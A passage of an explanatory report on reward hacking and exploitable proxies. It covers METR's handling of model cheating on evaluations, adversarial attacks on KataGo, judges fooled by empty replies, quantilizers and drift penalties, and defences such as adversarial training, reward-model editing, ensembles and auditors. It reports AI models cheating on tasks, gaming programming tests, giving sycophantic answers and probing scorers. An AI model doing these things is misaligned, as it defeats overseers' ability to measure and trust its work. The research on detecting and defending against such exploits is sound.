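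Each of these treatments can skew the measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means. Discarding the attempts would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

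METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught all the cheating, because any it missed would count as honest success. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

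In August 2026, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. They found that agents in a cyber evaluation at OpenAI seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

We can use the board game Go to test whether exploits persist only because today's judges and scorers aren't good enough. The best Go programs already play far better than any person, and the rules settle who has won. KataGo, one of these programs, uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning and looks ahead through possible moves. This estimate is a proxy for the target, which is the actual result.

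In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even amateurs can beat this adversary. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still gives a high estimate of its chance of winning many moves after it has irreversibly lost. Those positions are exploits because the proxy, KataGo's estimate, is high while the target, its actual chance of winning, is as low as it can be.

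Playing better did little to protect the original version of KataGo from adversaries. When it doesn't look ahead, it is about as strong as a top-100 European professional, and it lost all 1,000 games against an adversary. Looking ahead makes it superhuman, but it still lost more than 97% of its games against an adversary.

Training KataGo on the attack helped more. From December 2022, its developers started about 0.1% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The retrained program could beat the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then trained new adversaries against later versions. They also tried *iterated adversarial training*, which alternates between training an adversary against the program and training the program to resist it. *Beyond the Board* (2024), from FAR.AI, reports the result after nine rounds.

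| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attack | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Enough for superhuman play | Ring attack | Over 97% |
| December 2023 | 512 | A new kind of attack | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | New version of the ring attack | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Another version of the ring attack | 56% |
| After nine rounds of iterated training | 65,536 | New adversary | 42% |

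The figures are not directly comparable, because KataGo plays better when it examines more positions. But even at 65,536 positions per move, well above what it needs for superhuman play, it lost about half its games to these adversaries.

After nine rounds of adversarial training, the program could resist every adversary it had trained against, including the original, but a new adversary still beat it 42% of the time. Testing it only on known attacks would have missed this weakness.

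The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The resulting program was just short of superhuman, and the original attack still worked on it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that some of the defences stop known attacks, but none withstands an adversary that adapts to it.

Greater average skill therefore did not close the worst-case gap in Go. One likely reason is that ordinary practice games rarely or never produce the positions the adversary aims for, so a program can improve greatly without learning to handle them. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary that beat a defended program 90% of the time needed 26% as much computation as was used to train the program. Another needed 5% and won 81% of its games, but did worse when the program looked further ahead. An attacker without a laboratory's resources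 might not have enough computing power for either.

### Repairs, transfer and ordinary use

Some repairs worked. An early adversary beat KataGo by exploiting its readiness to pass, and the researchers stopped this with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to overwhelm the judge that checked its work. The researchers added one check of the agent's style, and the problem did not return in later experiments. This is better evidence than a test on the old exploit alone, because the agent could have found a new exploit in those experiments.

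Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge by retraining it with 20,000 examples of worthless replies. It then accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, while its agreement with people stayed at 0.90. None of the ten was among the new training examples, so the judge had generalized beyond them. But the ten were similar in kind to those examples, and the Go results show that a defender's record against known attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against new ones.

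An easier repair was to show the judge only the reply and the reference answer, without the question. This cut the share of empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before judging, and taking the majority of five verdicts, raised its average error from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Blocking one exploit may only lead the search to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the first exploited flaw blocked, and training exploited a different flaw only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. But one of their judges accepted each of the 14 flawed replies at most 0.4% of the time, and training never exploited that judge. A proxy can evidently be robust enough for a particular search, even if nobody has shown that it has no exploits.

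Attacks also often fail to transfer. The Go adversary that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. This counts against the claim that one attack beats every proxy, but is much weaker evidence that the other programs are safe. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it won its few games against the others with the same ring attack. Attacks can also transfer without training against the new judge, as the chatbot's did when it fooled GPT-4.1.

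Most users of these systems will never encounter the exploits. Students don't normally answer a mathematics question with an empty reply, and a player who asks KataGo about an ordinary game will get excellent advice. For such uses, average accuracy is usually the right measure. But an exploit may not stay rare once people know about it. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn the ring attack and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

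## Conditions under which an imperfect proxy withstands search

Some imperfect proxies have no exploit. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on some finite sets of policies, a proxy can differ from the target without ranking any two policies in the wrong order. A more useful case is a proxy whose errors are small on every input, because then no amount of search can do much harm.

### A limit on every error

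Suppose U and V never differ by more than ε. Let x be the input with the highest proxy score and y the input with the highest target score.

- U overrates x by at most ε, so V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε.
- x has the highest proxy score, so U(x) ≥ U(y).
- U underrates y by at most ε, so U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε.

Together, these give V(x) ≥ V(y) − 2ε, so an optimizer loses at most 2ε. It can lose the full 2ε. For example, with ε = 1, if the best input is worth 10 but scores 9, and another is worth 8 but also scores 9, the optimizer may pick the second, losing 2.

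A hostile agent can submit anything with a proxy score of at least t. Any such input has V ≥ t − ε, by the first step alone. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the user accepted anything that scored 7 or more. If no error had been larger than 1, the agent could not have submitted anything worth less than 6, which would have ruled out C, worth −20.

Neither bound depends on how many inputs the searcher tries or how it chooses them. But it is hard to prove that the errors are this small. Average accuracy can't prove it, as Cross and colleagues' spiked proxies showed. Testers would also have to know how quickly the error can change between the inputs they test. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every input lies within a distance d of a tested one with an error of at most δ, then no error exceeds δ + Ld. An engineer can use this to certify a thermometer over a range of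 100 degrees, but in a space of 500 dimensions, testing only ten values along each dimension would take 10⁵⁰⁰ tests.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a uniform limit on error doesn't describe realistic proxies. One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The target is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which tracks journey times well when people drive normally. But when the researchers optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The cars stuck on the ramps could wait indefinitely, so the proxy's error had no limit.

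### Errors in one direction

If a proxy never overrates an input, it can underrate inputs enormously without harming a user who only needs accepted inputs to be good. The true value V(x) is then at least the proxy score U(x) for every input, so anything the user accepts at threshold t is worth at least t, and no exploit can exist.

The drawback is that the user may reject good inputs. In the extreme case, a proxy that gives every input the lowest possible score never overrates anything, but it is useless. If a developer knows that no error exceeds ε, they can instead subtract ε from every score. The user then accepts nothing worth less than t and rejects only inputs worth less than t + 2ε.

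Most known failures involve the opposite error. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward function overly optimistic if it never gives less than the true reward. They write that rewards of roughly this kind explain most examples in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking. In one, an agent in a racing game circles through the same checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

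Proof checkers are a good example of a proxy that errs only in the safe direction. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. It will reject a true theorem whose proof has a gap, and it can't read an ordinary proof written in English. But if the axioms are true, the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, and the checker has no bugs, it will never accept a false theorem, no matter how many proofs someone submits.

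The usual reply is that the formal statement may be a poor proxy for what people want. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. The proof is valid, but the program is an exploit because it passes the check without doing anything useful. The developer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

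Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a similar statement for a helpful answer or a well-run electricity grid. Proof checking is still valuable where someone can write the statement, because people then examine a few lines for exploits instead of a proof that may run to thousands of pages.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

If a proxy does have exploits, its user can limit the search. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 as an alternative to picking the input with the highest score. It starts from a distribution of inputs that people trust, such as the plans experienced engineers would write. It ranks these inputs by the proxy and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

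Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the trusted distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. Inputs below the top fraction drop to zero, and those within it become 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(x) is never more than P(x)/q. Multiply both sides by any cost c(x) that is never negative, then add up over all inputs:

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x).

The expected cost therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q. If q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution has an expected cost of one millionth, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most one ten-thousandth. The bound holds for any proxy, even one that gives its highest scores to the worst plans.

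For this kind of search, the share of bad inputs matters again. Making exploits ten times rarer may only delay an optimizer, but it cuts the quantilizer's bound to a tenth. Random search with a small budget works similarly, since the best of N draws is an exploit at most N times as often as a single draw. In the earlier best-of-N example, one input in a million was an exploit with U = 10 and V = −5, and U equalled V on the rest. A quantilizer drawing from the same inputs would do as follows.

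| Top fraction (q) | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 50% | 0.0 |

The quantilizer illustrates how a proxy that would ruin an unrestricted agent can still help a restricted one, as Marklund and colleagues' third theorem also implies. But the bound applies to a single use. Ten thousand uses, each with a one in ten thousand risk of disaster, would produce one disaster on average. The quantilizer also has to choose whole plans rather than individual steps. If it chose each of 20 steps separately with q = 0.5, a disastrous sequence could become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

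The main objection is that somebody has to choose the trusted distribution. If it contains only ordinary engineers' plans, the top 1% will be no better than good engineers' plans. If a task needs a plan that engineers would think of once in a billion tries, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound becomes useless. Adding stranger plans makes the distribution more useful but less trustworthy. Confirming a failure rate of one in a million takes millions of tests. A model trained to imitate engineers may also produce dangerous plans more often than they do. If it does so 100 times as often, the risk could be 100 times as high.

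The objection is strong for tasks that people can't already do reasonably well. For other tasks, the designers of a quantilizer need to know less than the designers of an optimizer. They need to know how much harm plans from the trusted distribution do on average, rather than how good each plan is.

### Penalties for drift

The usual drift penalty in chatbot training limits search less strictly. Developers maximize the model's average proxy score minus β times its KL divergence from the original model, which is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new model's answers. Here π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the new and original models. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

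The KL divergence averages a logarithm, so it allows some rare answers to become common. With a divergence of 1, a kind of answer the original model gave one time in a million can reach a probability of about 9.5%. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.37, so it can raise that probability to at most about 2.7 in a million.

Whether a KL penalty works depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy scores under the penalty while being no better than the original model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the policies in the theorem need not be any worse than the original model.

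Suppose, for example, that one answer in t² scores above t, so that one in a trillion scores above a million. If a model gives one of those one-in-a-trillion answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is at least 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2. Under the power law, aiming for even rarer answers lets the average score grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no value of β prevents this.

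When errors are light-tailed, the best policy under the penalty improves on the original model, and weakening the penalty can raise V without limit, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same result. This requires the errors to be independent of V.

The heavy-tailed result proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the power-law example, training would have to discover answers that the original model gives once in a trillion tries. Errors also seemed light-tailed in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured, though the researchers warned that future sources of reward might be different because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. Even light tails are not enough for safety if the errors depend on V, and true quality fell despite a KL penalty in several of the experiments on reward models and judges.

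### Penalizing the ratio itself

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the new model's answers. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so an answer that becomes a million times as likely counts as only about 14 in that average, but as about a million in the χ² average. With a χ² divergence of 1, a kind of answer that originally had a one-in-a-million probability can reach only about 0.1%.

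They assume that proxy and target have a positive correlation, r, over what the original policy does. They call a proxy hackable if optimizing it fully can produce a policy with a lower true reward than the original. (This is a much stricter standard than Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which almost every imperfect proxy is hackable.) Their main theorem states that

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

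where they measure each gain in standard deviations under the original policy. It applies to any policy that does only things the original might have done.

To see why, we can split U into a part proportional to V and a remainder uncorrelated with V under the original policy. A new policy can favour inputs with a large remainder, but with a divergence of χ² it can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. The theorem subtracts the most that the remainder could have contributed to the gain in U.

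In the best-of-N example, r is about 0.9999 and √(1 − r²) is about 0.015. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² divergence of 99, so the deduction is about 0.15. Its proxy gain is 2.7, so its true gain is at least about 2.5. A policy that always chooses an exploit has a χ² divergence of about a million and a deduction of 15. Its proxy gain is 10, so the theorem guarantees only that V is no lower than about −5, which is the value of an exploit.

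The second proposed change is to compare which situations the two policies reach, not just how they act in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original in its actions, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The distinction would matter for an AI agent that acts over many steps, but it doesn't for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

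The researchers tested several penalties with five training runs each and reported the median true reward. Higher values are better in every column, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
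| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The χ² penalty prevented severe failures in all four settings. It achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose simulation but little in the pandemic simulation, since a policy that has to stay close to a mediocre one can't improve much. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. A larger reward model stood in for the chatbot's target, and the researchers left the chatbot's last row empty because they found that training could exploit that model too.

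These figures are for whichever penalty strength worked best. A developer who can't measure true reward would have to choose the strength another way, such as by estimating r from the original policy's behaviour, as the theorem suggests.

### Repairing the proxy as exploits appear

Developers can also look for exploits and correct the proxy. A correction may leave fewer exploits, make the remaining ones harder to find, or leave none. Testing on a fixed set of cases can show only that known kinds of error have become rarer, while an attack with a stated budget can show that exploits have become harder to find. Developers would need a proof, such as one that bounds every error, to show that no exploits remain.

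If the searcher is an optimizer, the developer doesn't have to find every exploit, only those that score higher than the best good option. This is why a few corrections may be enough in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method. They train a policy on the current proxy, compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, ask which behaviour is preferable, and adjust the proxy before training again. When the proxy ranks two behaviours wrongly, they could raise the better one's score or lower the worse one's. They favour lowering because they assume that most harmful errors are overestimates.

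In simulations designed to cause reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the researchers generated the preferences with a statistical model instead of asking people, who might not notice a subtle failure. An exploit that no longer ranks first may still pass a threshold, so this kind of repair offers less protection against a hostile agent.

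### Training on several attacks at once

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on several kinds of attack at once, then attacked it on 100 prompts. In three of the four attacks, a search edited a rejected answer to try to make it outscore the preferred one, testing 256 variants at each of up to 512 steps. In the fourth, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted any rise in its score as a success.

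| Attack | Success before the repair | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Word swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Word swaps that a language model finds plausible | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

After the repair, all three searches took more steps on average to find an exploit, and the small problem with inserted sentences almost disappeared. The averages somewhat exaggerate the increase because they count every failed attack as 512 steps. Among successful attacks with crude edits, the average rose from about 68 steps to 136. The plausible word swaps still succeeded almost every time, and they don't require access to the model's parameters. The researchers emphasize that no method was perfectly robust to any attack.

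Training against one attack sometimes helped against others. Reward models trained on crude edits also became more robust to gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa. But another common method, training a model on small disturbances to its internal representation of words, did not reliably help against inserted sentences. In rerankers, which sort search results, light training on crude edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 28.9%.

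The combined repair wasn't always the strongest, either. A reward model trained harder on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rate of those swaps to 42.0% and that of crude edits to 30.3%, but it remained more vulnerable than the combined repair to inserted sentences, at 1.04%.

How robust a repaired model looks depends heavily on how many variants an attacker can try. The researchers tested a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a search engine. Repair cut the success rate of a small attack from 72% to 9%. When the attack could try 16 times as many variants, repair cut its success rate only from 99.7% to 78%. The smaller attack alone would have suggested that the repair had removed most exploits, when it had mainly made them harder to find.

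Even so, making a proxy harder to exploit can help when the search is ordinary training. In the chatbot comparison mentioned earlier, a learned judge rated answers from the chatbot trained with the repaired reward model higher, but only by a small margin. With the weaker of two drift penalties, that chatbot won 46% of comparisons and lost 43%.

### Editing the reward model directly

Many reward models compute their score in a final step simple enough to edit by hand. The model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and multiplies each by a fixed weight. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs in which a reward model preferred a flawed answer to a good one. For each kind of flaw, they averaged the difference in h between the two answers. They then adjusted the weights, without further training, so that the score would no longer rise when h moved in those directions.

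The researchers tested the method with 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of flaw, such as false claims of authority or missing caveats. The two answers in most pairs had similar lengths and structures, so a reward model couldn't separate them by length alone. Before editing, eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the 967 pairs kept for the final test.

The paper reports an average improvement of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw that the edits targeted, but its results table implies a gain of about 24 points, from 62% to 86%. The text also reports that performance on the other kinds of flaw improved for all eight models, but in the table it fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them.

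This is evidence that the edited models make fewer errors on known kinds of flaw. The researchers didn't search these models for new exploits or use them to train a chatbot, so the results don't show whether the remaining exploits are harder to find. Removing a few directions leaves many others in which a search could still raise the score.

### Ensembles and auditors

An *ensemble* combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores. If one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points and the rest are right, the average overrates it by only 2. If all five make the same mistake, averaging doesn't help. An ensemble should therefore work well against attacks that don't transfer between models, such as those Bukharin and colleagues found, but poorly against errors that come from shared training data.

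Beigi and colleagues compared ensembles with other defences, including their own method, *adversarial reward auditing*. They first trained a language model to exploit a fixed reward model while training an auditor to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then trained a chatbot as usual, but reduced the reward for any answer the auditor flagged as suspicious. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

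| Training | Sycophantic answers | Programs that game the tests | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| No defence | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Reward model retrained on the discovered exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Every defence reduced exploitation, but none returned it to its level before training. The ensemble's results match the conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper cited by Beigi and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The auditor worked best, with almost no loss of helpfulness, but the chatbot still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training.

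The auditor works because the reward model's internal activity contains information that its score leaves out. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With the best settings, genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. An exploit could still earn a full reward if the auditor missed it.

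The auditor stays fixed while the chatbot trains, so it becomes part of the proxy, and the chatbot can learn to exploit its errors too. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to resist this because it has already faced a model that was trying to evade it, which is a harder challenge than ordinary training. That is plausible for exploits like those the auditor has seen. But in a separate experiment, an auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced the gaming of programming tests from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on that kind of gaming reduced it to 19.6%.
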